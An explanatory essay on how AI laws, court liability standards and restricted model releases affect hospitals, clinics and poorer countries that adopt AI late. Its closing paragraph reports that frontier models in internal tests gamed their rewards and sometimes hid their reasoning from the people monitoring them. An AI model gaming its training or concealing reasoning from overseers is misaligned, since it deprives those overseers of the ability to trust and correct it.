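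By 2015 four in five hospitals had at least a basic electronic health record system. *Electronic Health Record Adoption in US Hospitals* (Adler-Milstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2017) examined how hospitals used them. Only 37.5 percent had adopted at least eight of ten ways of using the data to measure their own performance, and 41.7 percent had at least eight of ten features for patients, such as viewing their records online. Critical access hospitals, which are small and remote, had about 40 percent lower odds of reaching the first threshold and 30 percent lower odds of reaching the second. Federal money had narrowed the gap in adoption, but a gap in use remained, much as Comin and Mestieri found for whole countries.

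The gap in use matters for AI because a hospital that cannot extract performance figures from its records will struggle to check a predictive model against its patients' outcomes.

There is some evidence of a safety gain, mostly at small hospitals. Lin, Jha and Adler-Milstein (2018), in *Electronic Health Records Associated with Lower Hospital Mortality After Systems Have Time to Mature*, followed deaths among Medicare patients from 2008 to 2013. Each record-keeping function that a hospital added in those years was associated with a death rate 0.21 percentage points lower per year, and small and non-teaching hospitals accounted for most of the improvement. Hospitals that added functions may have been improving in other ways too. Still, exempting small hospitals from the programme, and so from its payments, might have denied them the benefit they were best placed to gain. None of the three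 studies measured what the systems cost small hospitals to run, or whether the later penalties pushed any of them towards closing.

### European privacy law and small web companies

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, took effect in May 2018. Complying takes capacity, because a firm must know what personal data it holds, have a legal reason for using it and be able to show both. Small firms get few exemptions.

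Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, studied how the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) changed the market for vendors that supply websites with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. They recorded which vendors more than 27,000 popular websites used before and after the law. A week after it took effect, the websites were using 15 percent fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, and concentration in the vendor market rose by 17 percent, mostly to the benefit of Google and Facebook.

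Websites are responsible for what their vendors do with visitors' data, so a manager who cannot inspect dozens of vendors has good reason to keep the well-known ones, even though no regulator ordered anyone to drop the small ones. AI rules could have a similar effect. A hospital that is responsible for the tools it buys may prefer a large developer with extensive test results to a local one whose tool fits its patients better.

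Privacy improved at first because fewer companies received each visitor's data, but by the end of 2018 websites were using about as many vendors as before. Overall market concentration had also returned to its earlier level, though it stayed higher in advertising, which regulators were watching most closely. The study did not measure vendors' compliance costs or how many vendors went out of business, so the only harm to small firms it can show is the loss of customers.

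### Unsafe firms or merely small ones

Defenders of such rules can argue that the firms that close are the ones that should. If a plant closes because it cannot keep a cooler cold and prove it, its customers are better off, and Kaplow's model also allows for this case.

Ollinger has the best evidence on the point, although it predates the 1996 rule. Inspectors already marked plants on a long list of sanitation tasks, so he could compare those with the worst records to the rest and see which were gone four years later. The table covers plants with less than half the average output and plants with more than twice the average.

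| Share gone by 1996 | Middling sanitation record | Worst tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Small slaughter plants | 9.6% | 4.0% |
| Large slaughter plants | 2.9% | 7.1% |
| Small processing plants | 10.0% | 15.0% |
| Large processing plants | 4.8% | 7.3% |

The dirtiest plants were the most likely to close among large slaughter plants and all processing plants, but the least likely to close among small slaughter plants. Ollinger attributes this to whether buyers can trace bad meat to the plant. They can trace it to a sausage maker, which sells under its own name, or to a big slaughterhouse, which may be a supermarket's only supplier. A small slaughterhouse sells carcasses that buyers mix with other people's, so it can skimp on cleaning without losing customers. Only two of the 50 dirtiest small slaughter plants (4 percent) closed, but the pattern also appears in his statistical model.

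Ollinger concludes that stricter enforcement would mostly remove plants that were likely to leave anyway. His figures fit this conclusion for processors and large slaughterhouses. For small slaughterhouses, they suggest that the market was failing to remove the worst plants. This makes a better case for regulating small slaughterhouses, provided the rule separates clean plants from dirty ones.

The 1996 rule may not have done that well, because a clean plant with three workers had to write the same kind of plan as a dirty one. The Salmonella results also count against the idea that small plants are generally less safe. In every year from 2000 to 2002, very small plants had the lowest rate in ground beef and the highest in cows and bulls.

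Muth and colleagues' models of plant exits after 1996 included each plant's size, age, region and local wages, but no measure of how clean it was. If the extra exits came mostly from the dirtiest tenth of plants, the rule was working as intended, but if they were spread evenly across clean and dirty plants, it was closing plants for being small. Joining the models' data to the plants' sanitation records might settle the question for meat, though with only 20 to 35 extra exits among very small plants, the answer could still be uncertain.

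The evidence from Jharkhand is much clearer. The vast majority of people who lost their grain were entitled to it but lacked a linked identity number, a matching fingerprint or a dealer with enough stock. Nobody has shown that the small vendors that websites dropped in 2018 handled data worse than Google did.

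## The text of AI laws: what they assume about developers and deployers

Like the American meat rule of 1996, the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires small organisations as well as large ones to write down how they control hazards. It places some duties on the developer, which it calls the provider, and others on the deployer.

The heaviest duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it serves a listed sensitive use, such as hiring, education, policing or deciding who receives public benefits. It is also high-risk if it is a safety part of a regulated product that needs an outside safety check, such as a lift or a medical device. Software that reads chest X-rays is usually a regulated product.

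### What a deployer must do

Since February 2025, nearly every organisation that uses AI, whatever the risk, has had a duty concerning its staff's AI literacy, the knowledge a person needs to use AI sensibly. At first, these deployers had to take measures to ensure a sufficient level of literacy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, requires only that they take measures to support literacy, without guaranteeing any particular level in any individual. Lawmakers made the change to spare smaller firms the burden. A clinic with two nurses can now probably comply by giving them an afternoon with free training material, but it has less reason to check whether they learned anything.

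The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out deployers' duties for high-risk systems. A deployer must follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system and assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority to oversee it. If it controls the system's automatic logs, it must keep them for at least six months, and any input data it controls must suit the system's purpose. It must tell employees when it uses such a system at work and, for listed uses, tell the people whom the decisions concern.

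The Act sets no staffing levels or budgets, so the table gives a rough estimate of what each duty takes in practice.

| Duty | Staff | Records | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support AI literacy | Someone to arrange training | A note of what the training covered | A few hours per worker |
| Oversee the system | Someone who can judge its output and overrule it | Who reviewed what, and when they stepped in | Skilled time whenever the system runs |
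| Supply suitable data | Someone who can spot bad data | Usable files on patients or clients | Better equipment or data entry |
| Monitor, and stop if necessary | Someone who would notice a fault | Outcomes to compare with the output | A fallback while the system is off |
| Keep logs | Someone who can retrieve them | The logs | Storage, usually cheap |
| Assess the impact on rights | Someone who can describe the risks | An account of the process and who it affects | Days of writing before first use |

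Oversight is probably the hardest duty to fulfil and the easiest to fake. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies often offer an organisation chart as proof of oversight. An inspector should instead expect a named reviewer with the power to decide, a rule for when to step in, and a record of what happened when the system misbehaved. Even this evidence can mislead, because a clinic could keep perfect records and name as its reviewer one of the health workers in Kano, who could hardly tell good suggestions from bad ones.

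The duty to supply suitable data can move responsibility from the developer to the clinic. Google's eye-screening tool rejected photographs that Thai nurses took in poor lighting. Under the EU's rule, the clinic would probably be responsible for the lighting, since its nurses take the pictures.

A deployer that has reason to think an AI system is dangerous must stop using it and tell the developer and the regulator. If the system reads X-rays, a city hospital can send the scans to a radiologist instead. A clinic with no radiologist within a day's travel would have to stop reading X-rays, so its manager has a reason not to look hard for faults in the system.

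Financial institutions meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules that financial law already imposes on them. This avoids duplication, but it helps organisations that already have compliance departments. The clinic has to start from nothing, and its nurses do the extra work between patients. The World Bank uses the term "counterproductive computing" for systems that distract overstretched public servants so much that their main work suffers.

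### An impact assessment without a local test

Public bodies and private organisations that provide public services must also assess a listed system's impact on people's rights before first using it. So must deployers that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Article 27* sets out the six parts of the assessment:

- how the deployer will use the system
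- for how long and how often
- which groups it may affect
- what harm they might suffer
- how people will oversee it
- what the deployer will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain

The deployer sends the result of the assessment to the regulator. In similar cases, the deployer may rely on an earlier assessment or on one by the developer, which helps a village council with no specialist. The European Commission's AI Office must also supply a questionnaire to make the task easier. But the burden can differ between countries. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that the assessment is a minimum, and that national authorities may scrutinise a system more rigorously before a public body uses it. The rules for developers, by contrast, are the same across the EU.

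None of the six parts clearly requires the deployer to test the system on local people. The World Bank recommends such tests, repeated as conditions change. It suggests that an agency using AI to find poor households could survey a sample to check whether the system chose the right ones. In one study in Bangladesh, a model that chose poor households made about 20 percent more errors than a conventional method. A council could describe such a model carefully in all six parts without discovering that the conventional method made fewer errors.

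Monitoring might reveal the problem later, but the deployer's duty is to monitor according to the developer's instructions. If those instructions don't call for a local test, a European hospital could skip it, as about four in ten American hospitals with predictive models did. The Act therefore requires less technical capacity of deployers than its critics sometimes suppose, and it also gives patients less protection.

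### Who gets the relief for small firms

The EU AI Act does not exempt small deployers from Article 26. Most of its relief for small firms is for developers, who can use a simplified form for their technical documents, scale their quality management system to their size, and pay lower fees for outside assessments. In July 2026 lawmakers extended some of this relief to somewhat larger firms. The law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the simplified route leaves many substantive requirements in place.

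Most of the help small deployers get is advice. Under the European Commission's *Article 62*, national governments must organise training and answer questions about the Act from small firms, deployers and, where appropriate, local public authorities. The usefulness of this help depends on how many people a government hires to answer questions.

Small firms also face lower maximum fines. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, the maximum fine for breaching Article 26 is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company and whichever is lower for a small or medium-sized one. A private clinic with a turnover of €2 million therefore risks at most €60,000, while a hospital company with a turnover of €300 million risks up to €15 million. The impact assessment is not among the duties that carry this fine, although national governments can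 set their own penalties.

A clinic that belongs to a village council may not qualify for the lower limit on fines for small firms, because the EU's definition of a small firm generally excludes enterprises in which public bodies hold a quarter or more of the shares or votes. National governments decide whether and how much to fine public authorities, so the clinic's possible fine depends on which country it is in.

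An organisation that adapts a tool gets the least help. If a clinic turns a general chatbot into a system for sorting emergency patients, the clinic takes on the developer's legal duties. The original supplier must then hand over its documentation, describe known faults and give the clinic enough access to test the system. But the supplier has none of these obligations if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. This exemption is fair to a company that never intended its chatbot for medicine, though it means a single contract clause can leave the clinic without the information it needs to fulfil its duties.

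### The delay to 2027 and 2028

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for listed uses and a year later for regulated products. The July regulation moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, delays of 16 and 12 months. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), accordingly gives 2028 as the expected year for the Act to take full effect.

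The European Union gave two main reasons for the delay. The technical standards developers would follow to comply with the Act were late, and so were the national authorities meant to enforce it. Chowdhury and Das (2026), in *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce*, report that only eight of the 27 member states had formally designated enforcement bodies by April 2026, although the deadline was August 2025.

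The extra time can fix both problems, since governments can appoint regulators and committees can finish standards. It does little for a clinic that cannot find a competent person to oversee its software, because the clinic will probably still be unable to find one by 2028. Meanwhile, people assessed using high-risk systems must do without the new safeguards, though older laws on data protection, discrimination and medical devices still apply.

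The delay also enlarges an exemption for older products. A developer that has sold even one copy of a high-risk model before the new start date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't change the design significantly. A private clinic could therefore buy X-ray software in 2031 that nobody had assessed under the AI Act. The older model may well be cheaper, so clinics with little money would be the most likely to buy it.

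Retraining the model on the clinic's own patients might count as a significant change and end the exemption. That would give the developer a reason not to retrain a model that fits those patients poorly. Public hospitals have more protection, because systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whatever their age.

### How much the EU's rules cost

Estimates of the cost differ by a factor of ten or more. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, attributes to the European Commission an estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank that opposed the proposal, warned that a small or medium-sized firm could pay up to €400,000.

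Researchers at CEPS, the Brussels institute whose data the think tank had used, objected that most of the €400,000 was the cost of building a quality management system from scratch. Many firms already have one, especially in regulated industries such as medical devices. The Act also requires only developers to have such a system, so a clinic that buys a tool would not pay for it directly.

The dispute matters most in small markets. In the earlier example, each of the ten clinics would pay €40,000 at the think tank's figure but about €4,000 at the top of the Commission's range, which a clinic might be able to afford. Which figure is more accurate depends partly on whether the developer is an established medical company or a new firm with no quality system, and small-language markets may rely more on new firms.

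Neither figure measures what the deployer spends. In its original 2021 proposal, the Commission estimated that human oversight would cost users of high-risk systems €5,000 to €8,000 a year. The 25-bed hospital in the earlier example could probably afford that for a tool worth $25,000 a year, but a village clinic that saves €3,000 a year with its tool could not.

### Laws that apply only to large developers

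Some American states have taken a different approach. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers large developers of the most advanced models. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also requires published frameworks, gives developers 15 days to report incidents, and protects whistleblowers. An Illinois law will require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

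These laws put no duty on a clinic, a school or a farmer, which is evidence against the claim that AI safety law in general shuts out late adopters. The firms that must comply have the staff and money to do it, and they can spread the cost over a very large number of customers. If a developer with $500 million in annual revenue spent $5 million a year on compliance and passed on the full cost, a $20 monthly subscription would go up by 20 cents.

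Late adopters can still feel the effects indirectly, through price, availability and contract terms. A developer is unlikely to abandon New York or California because of a reporting rule, but it might well skip a small, poor country that copied the rule and had few paying customers. A developer worried about being blamed for accidents can also forbid medical uses in its contract, or require the buyer to have a trained supervisor. A clinic that accepts this requirement takes on a duty that no legislature voted for, without the training and advice that EU lawmakers attached to their version.

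These effects are plausible, but the laws are too new for anyone to have measured them. The price effect is probably tiny. Contract terms may matter more, but developers restricted medical uses before any of these laws existed, so it would be hard to tell which restrictions the laws caused.

The state laws also do little about the mistakes that late adopters are most likely to suffer. Lawmakers wrote them to prevent catastrophes, such as a model helping someone build a weapon. A developer could comply fully with SB 53 while its model recommended the wrong laboratory tests in Kano. A small local firm that builds a medical tool on that model falls below the revenue threshold, which keeps the firm in business but means its patients have to rely on some other law.

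### Copied laws

Few of the world's AI rules come from places where AI arrives late. The Global Observatory's *When It Comes to Responsible and Safe AI* (2024) describes a count of more than 470 sets of AI rules, standards and principles. Europe, the United States and China produced 63 percent of them, and African countries 2 percent. The count gives a company's voluntary principles the same weight as a national law, so it is a better measure of who writes about AI rules than of who is bound by them.

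Governments elsewhere often borrow from these models. Bangladesh's national AI policy, released in early 2026, proposes seven regulatory bodies, compulsory impact assessments for high-risk systems and an oversight committee with some of the powers of a court. Chowdhury and Das, both former Bangladeshi civil servants, compare it to something the EU might produce. The country's major government databases cannot exchange data, and only 38 percent of the rural population is online. One of the proposed bodies, a data authority, would probably start with about a dozen officials on loan from a ministry, most with no background in machine learning.

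Rwanda approved its AI policy in April 2023 and expected it to cost $76.5 million over five years. By the end of 2023 it had raised $1.2 million, or 1.6 percent of the total. It may have raised more since, but the office meant to oversee responsible AI still had not opened in April 2026. Ghana, which launched its AI strategy in 2023, had not opened its equivalent office either, and Indonesia had not set up the ethics council it promised in 2020.

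Development economists call this pattern "isomorphic mimicry". Lant Pritchett, Michael Woolcock and Matt Andrews adapted the term from biology, where a harmless snake may survive because it looks like a venomous one. A government can likewise win approval from donors, investors and other governments by creating institutions that look like those of a successful state, whether or not they work. It gets that approval when it publishes the law, before it has to pay for inspectors.

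Governments have several reasons to copy AI policy from elsewhere. EU rules tend to spread because companies and governments want to keep access to the European market. Foreign advisers bring the models they know, and Ghana, Rwanda and Bangladesh all worked with Germany's development agency and UNESCO. Companies also have an interest in what the policies say. Chowdhury and Das report that Google committed $2.1 million to developing Nigeria's 2025 strategy, which drew on a company report recommending cloud services of the kind Google sells.

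African AI policies do more than copy the EU's, though. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, find that the African Union's non-binding AI strategy sorts risks differently from the EU. It gives separate attention to environmental damage and to the loss of local knowledge, partly because of Africa's experience with mining and oil pollution. Rwanda's policy concentrates on a few practical problems, such as access to health care and rural services. The share of Rwandans online rose from 26 percent in 2020 to 62 percent in 2024, and spending on internet access before inspectors may be a sensible choice for a government.

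A copied law can also leave out parts of the original. One of the AI bills before Nigeria's parliament requires risk assessments but, according to Okolo and Raji, does not sort systems by level of risk as the EU does. Read literally, it could put the same burden on a village school's chatbot and a national bank's lending model. Kenya's bill would create a professional society and license work with AI and robots. Critics say it is too narrow and lacks effective enforcement.

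Events since April have strengthened Chowdhury and Das's argument. They had pointed out that the EU was struggling despite having an AI Office with about 140 staff and decades of experience with regulation. Three months later the EU postponed its high-risk rules, partly because member states had not set up the necessary authorities. A government that copied the Act's structure in early 2026 was copying a design that had not yet worked in the EU.

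### When nobody can enforce the rule

Chowdhury and Das argue that an unenforced law can harm late adopters, even though it cannot stop a clinic from using anything, because it leads people to believe they are protected when they aren't. Its burden may also fall unevenly, since a foreign hospital chain or an aid-funded clinic may follow the law on paper because its lawyers or donors insist, while a careless vendor ignores it at no risk.

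This problem seems common, since the World Bank found that data protection authorities in low-income countries are more likely than those in rich countries to call their budgets inadequate. These are officials' opinions of their own funding, and few officials anywhere call their budgets generous, so the difference between the groups is more informative than either group's answer. In a global index that Chowdhury and Das cite, middle-income countries trail rich ones by over 40 percentage points in putting AI rules into practice.

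The World Bank therefore advises governments to start by finding out how their rules on consumer protection, privacy, discrimination and medicine already apply to AI. They should then clarify or extend those rules where possible, and write new ones only for harms the existing rules don't cover. Any new rule should come with money to enforce it. Chowdhury and Das would likewise start with one well-funded regulator and two or three sectors instead of seven bodies and the whole economy.

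Existing law can work without an AI regulator. In China, a voice actress won about $34,000 in court after discovering that a commercial voice generator had used recordings of her without her consent. But she knew that someone had copied her voice. Other people may not know that AI was involved, and may be unable to pay a lawyer, such as a patient whose X-ray software missed a disease or a widow who lost her rations because an algorithm mistook her late husband for another man.

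Voluntary standards are another inexpensive start. They can turn a broad principle such as fairness into specific steps, and a poor country can use them without first drafting a law. The World Bank warns that they are not enough by themselves, because safeguards don't always increase a company's profits. Without a regulator, a standard probably works best when a large buyer, such as a health ministry, refuses to buy products that don't meet it.

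### The case for safeguards from the start

Despite these limits, the World Bank argues against waiting for harm before regulating. AI's harms can spread as soon as a government connects a faulty system to an existing service, while its benefits come only once the complements are in place. A large failure that destroys public trust may also slow the country's adoption of useful AI.

The argument is strongest for systems that a government uses on a whole population, because one error affects everyone and people cannot go elsewhere. It is weaker for a tool that helps a single clinic, where a mistake affects fewer people and the alternative may be no diagnosis. Applying the same precautions to both would repeat the problem of the 25-bed hospital.

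The World Bank cites a survey of 48,000 people in 47 countries in which only 46 percent were willing to trust AI systems and 70 percent thought AI needed more regulation. These answers don't show that regulation would make people use AI more. People in developing countries were also more trusting than people in rich ones, and firms in developing countries say they haven't adopted AI mainly because of a lack of knowledge and high costs. In those countries, safeguards are probably worth having for the harm they prevent, even if they don't increase adoption.

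## Court decisions and release policies: blamed for not using AI, or kept from it

Courts and developers, as well as legislatures, make rules about AI. After an accident, a judge can decide that a careful person would have used a certain tool, and others in the trade will then feel obliged to use it. But the tool's developer can refuse to sell it to some of them. In principle, a patient could sue a rural doctor for not using software that the developer refused to sell to the doctor. A court would almost certainly excuse the doctor. Cases are harder when the doctor could have bought the software but had reasons not to use it.

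### The tugs without working radios

In March 1928 the tugs Montrose and T. J. Hooper left Norfolk, Virginia, for New York, each towing three coal barges. The weather was fair when they passed the harbour at the Delaware Breakwater around midnight on 8 March. The next day a gale blew up off New Jersey, and each tug lost a barge and its coal, though the crews survived. In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, blamed both the barges, whose pumps had failed, and the tugs, neither of which had a working radio that would have picked up the storm warnings.

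Economics students still read what Judge Learned Hand wrote about the tugs' radios, which Whitney's class handout, *The T.J. Hooper*, reprints. Four other tows took shelter at the breakwater, and at least three of their masters had received the morning forecast. The Montrose and the Hooper carried radios, but these belonged to the crew and did not work. Only one company on the coast supplied its tugs with radios, so the owner could say that going without them was normal. Hand replied that a whole trade may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and that courts must decide what care requires.

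Hand found that a suitable radio was cheap, reasonably reliable if maintained, and a great protection, so his ruling does not necessarily mean that everyone slow to adopt a useful tool is negligent. Tugs along the coast could also all pick up the same forecast, which described the waters they were sailing in, but a medical AI tool trained on patients in another country may be less accurate for local patients.

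Hand later turned this kind of reasoning into a test, as Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau explain in *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, a 2019 article by two law professors and a computer scientist. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

cost of the precaution < fall in the probability of harm × size of the harm

Suppose software for reading scans costs $12,000 a year, including testing, and prevents one serious missed diagnosis in every 2,000 scans. If a missed diagnosis does $100,000 of harm, the software prevents $50 of harm per scan on average. A hospital with 20,000 scans a year would be negligent to go without it, because it would be accepting $1 million of harm to save $12,000. A clinic with 200 scans a year would not be, because the software would prevent only $10,000 of harm.

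Under this test, a clinic would be negligent for not using the software if it does more than 240 scans a year, or more than 480 if the software works half as well on its patients. The test therefore already protects small clinics, provided the court uses local figures. Where the software works half as well, a clinic with 300 scans a year would be negligent only if the court used the developer's figures. But a clinic that cannot afford to test the software has no local figures to give the court.

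### Country doctors and the locality rule

American courts were long more lenient with doctors than with tug owners. A doctor could usually defend herself by showing that she had followed her profession's customs, and under the locality rule courts compared her only with doctors in similar places.

The rule goes back to *Small v. Howard*, which the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court decided in 1880. A doctor in a village of 2,500 people treated a severe wound that called for considerable surgical skill, and the patient sued him. The court held that he needed only the skill of ordinary doctors in similar places, not that of eminent city surgeons. However, the trial judge had also told the jury that a doctor who was not qualified for a case should send the patient to someone who was.

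The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court overruled its own decision 88 years later, in *Brune v. Belinkoff* (1968). An anaesthetist in New Bedford, a city of 100,000 about fifty miles from Boston, had given a woman in childbirth eight milligrams of a spinal anaesthetic, and she complained afterwards of a weak, numb leg. That dose was customary in New Bedford, but other doctors testified that good practice called for five milligrams or less. The trial judge told the jury that the anaesthetist had to meet only New Bedford's standard, even if the city's doctors were "fifty percent inferior" to Boston's. The jury found in his favour, and the higher court rejected the instruction as absurd.

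The locality rule was justified on the grounds that country doctors had little chance to keep up with medical advances and lacked modern equipment. By 1968 the court thought that better transport, communication and medical education had removed the first reason. It kept part of the second by still letting a jury consider the medical resources available to a doctor.

The rule also protected doctors from malpractice suits. Few doctors would testify against a colleague, and LSU Law Center's *The Locality Rule* explains that patients found it almost impossible to get the expert witnesses they needed. Most American courts now apply a national standard, at least to specialists, but LSU notes that some states have strengthened the locality rule because rural areas are short of care. According to MDedge, Louisiana holds general practitioners to a community standard and specialists to a national one.

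Swadron, Milano and Milano (2014), two of them emergency doctors, want to keep only the part of the locality rule about resources. In *A Resource-Based Locality Rule*, they recommend the test that Mississippi's highest court adopted in 1985, which compares a doctor with minimally competent colleagues across the country who have "the same general facilities, services, equipment and options". Distance is a poor guide to what a doctor can do, because a small emergency department may be just down the street from a major hospital with surgeons on hand all night.

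AI is hard to fit into this test because it is equipment that supplies knowledge. A national standard does not excuse a doctor who misses a rare disease because she has never heard of it, but a test based on resources might excuse her if her connection was down and the software could not suggest the disease.

### When AI outperforms the doctor

Froomkin and colleagues expect malpractice law to make AI compulsory for some kinds of diagnosis, assuming that AI will one day make fewer errors than human doctors by a statistically significant margin. Courts increasingly hold doctors to a national standard, based on what a reasonable doctor would do instead of what most doctors do. Doctors also have less reason to avoid AI than to avoid a new surgical device, since a clinic only needs to digitise a scan and send it to a remote computer. Once AI was more accurate, a doctor who missed a tumour without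 using it would need a good excuse, and insurers and hospitals would soon insist that doctors use it.

The X-ray has been cited as a precedent. In 1910 a court in Washington state accepted that doctors used X-rays only as a matter of extreme care. By 1928 an Oregon court thought that failing to X-ray an injured eye could be enough to support a negligence claim, and by 1961 the duty to X-ray injuries was firmly established. Courts can also favour the wrong tool. Early studies suggested that electronic monitoring of babies' heartbeats during labour would halve deaths and cerebral palsy. Later studies undermined that prediction, but the malpractice verdicts continued.

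Froomkin and colleagues accept that courts may treat teaching hospitals, rural hospitals and doctors practising alone differently, but they think this will affect only the speed and details of the change. Speed matters a great deal to late adopters, because if courts set the standard when city hospitals are ready, a clinic without a steady internet connection could face lawsuits for years before it can comply.

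The article also warns that a model can be less accurate on data from a different hospital, which weakens the article's case for one national duty. An AI system can therefore be better than doctors on average but worse than the doctor in a particular clinic.

They worry mainly about the long run. If AI replaces doctors in a specialty, future models will have little to learn from except earlier models' decisions, and nobody may notice when those decisions are poor. They therefore want the legal standard to require AI plus meaningful review by a doctor. They reject a return to the locality rule because it would discourage innovation, and hospitals could still save money by replacing doctors.

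They admit their standard may make care too expensive for some patients. In a district with no radiologist, nobody could meet it at any price.

### The law on not using AI in 2026

The clearest recent guidance comes from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that published its final statement on liability for AI harms on 7 July 2026, according to Freshfields (2026). Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports the group's view that professionals may be liable for failing to use AI when a competent member of their profession would have used it. The statement explains how existing law applies but, as the law firm Stevens & Bolton points out, is not binding.

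Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) describes the taskforce's example of a radiologist who does not use an AI system that is effective at finding tumours. An English court would ask whether a responsible body of professional opinion supported her choice, and whether that opinion stood up to logical analysis. Under the statement, reasonable care depends on the situation, so a rural radiologist could argue that hers was different. The patient would also have to prove that AI would have changed the outcome, which is difficult if nobody can reproduce what the system would have reported.

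A doctor who uses an AI tool without understanding it or checking its output may be negligent, and a public hospital probably can't escape liability by blaming the software. For a hospital that cannot afford training, not using AI is probably the safer legal choice today. That could change quickly. Bloomberg Tax's *Medical Pros Risk Malpractice Suits by Avoiding AI Innovation* predicts lawsuits over not using AI once professional bodies include AI in their guidelines.

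Berz, in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, sets a higher bar, arguing that a duty to use AI arises only where institutions have endorsed the tool and doctors know enough about it to make an informed judgement in context. This would protect a village doctor whose health ministry has never evaluated any software. It would also give the ministry a reason not to evaluate any, if it wanted to avoid creating duties that cost money.

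Courts have yet to settle the question, and surveys of opinion are small. Medical Economics (2025) describes focus groups with 18 surgeons from the United States and the EU. The surgeons did not see AI as part of the current standard of care, though many expected it to become so. Sara Gerke, the law professor whose team ran the groups, told Physicians Practice (2026) that the standard may be changing faster than most doctors realise.

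Jurors may also care how a doctor uses AI. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes a mock-jury study in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged, and a clot-dissolving drug made the bleeding worse. Participants sided with the patient less often when the radiologist had done an AI-assisted double read than when he had read the scan only once. Real juries might not react the same way, but if they did, hospitals with enough staff to read scans twice would be the best protected from liability.

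### For and against judging doctors locally

A local standard is fair to people who could not have done better. Without one, a doctor in a poor district might be liable for not using software her employer never bought, and might move to a city or stop treating difficult cases. A national standard can also overlook a good local reason for a different practice. The New Bedford anaesthetist said that obstetricians there pressed on the uterus during delivery, which required a higher level of anaesthesia than the methods used in Boston and New York.

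But a local standard also allows worse care for the patients who already have the worst care. It can even punish improvement, because the first doctor in a district to use AI departs from what local doctors usually do and may be liable if something goes wrong. Swadron and colleagues consider this one of the strongest arguments against the old rule, although they want to replace it with one based on resources.

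*The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior* follows states that began to hold doctors to national standards. The gap between state and national rates of various treatments and tests shrank by 30 to 50 percent, so the law evidently influenced what doctors did, but there was no associated change in patients' health. This gives little support to the claim that replacing local standards with national ones saves lives. The result comes from American states, however, and is much weaker evidence about clinics that lack power or an X-ray machine.

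A standard based on resources also needs a limit, because owners decide how much to spend. A profitable hospital chain could leave its rural clinics without software and then plead that the clinics lacked resources. In the tug case, the sets on board were broken, and Hand held the tugs' owner responsible for failing to equip them properly. A court could likewise excuse a nurse for working without AI and still ask whether the chain that employs her should have bought it. This approach would do less where the owner is a village council with no money to spend.

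Lack of equipment does not excuse a doctor from every duty. MDedge quotes a doctor who argues that someone without the facilities for an emergency caesarean should still know when a patient needs one. Doctors still have a duty to refer such a patient, as they did in 1880, but a referral protects her only if she can reach the hospital.

### Models that only some people can use

Developers sometimes decide that a model is too dangerous to offer to everyone. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of Astra after finding that the model posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). At the start of September the company said it would soon release Astra broadly but would at first limit its most powerful cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026)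 reports that Astra had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity abilities.

A town's water utility could therefore use Astra to write letters, but it would need to count as a trusted tester to use the full model to look for weaknesses in its own systems. Suppose the utility needs nine months with the full model to find and fix these weaknesses. The table shows how long attackers with an equally strong model could exploit them.

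| Release policy | Utility gets full model | Attackers get an equivalent | Months exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open to all at once | Month 0 | Month 0 | 9 |
| Restricted for six months | Month 6 | Month 6 | 9 |
| Restricted, but attackers find another source | Month 6 | Month 3 | 12 |
| Restricted, with the utility among the testers | Month 0 | Month 6 | 3 |

Even when restricting a model to a test group works, it only delays the danger to a utility outside the group. The delay still helps if the utility's software vendors are testers and release patches in the meantime. The utility would do best as a tester itself, but each additional tester makes a leak more likely, and many small utilities have no one who could run the model anyway.

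How developers and governments choose who gets access also matters. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) describes investors and executives who wanted clear rules on access to the most advanced models instead of case-by-case decisions under government influence. Small organisations have even more reason to want published rules, since they are less likely to have someone to argue their case in private.

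Anthropic relies heavily on a model it calls Model 2 for its own work and has no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company describes it as one of many exploratory versions that it never intended to sell, so a company may keep a model unreleased for reasons other than danger.

In November, however, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest models could be released safely. More than two dozen sources told her that the models had become difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Reward-based training had made the models better at gaming their rewards, and the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning from the people monitoring them.

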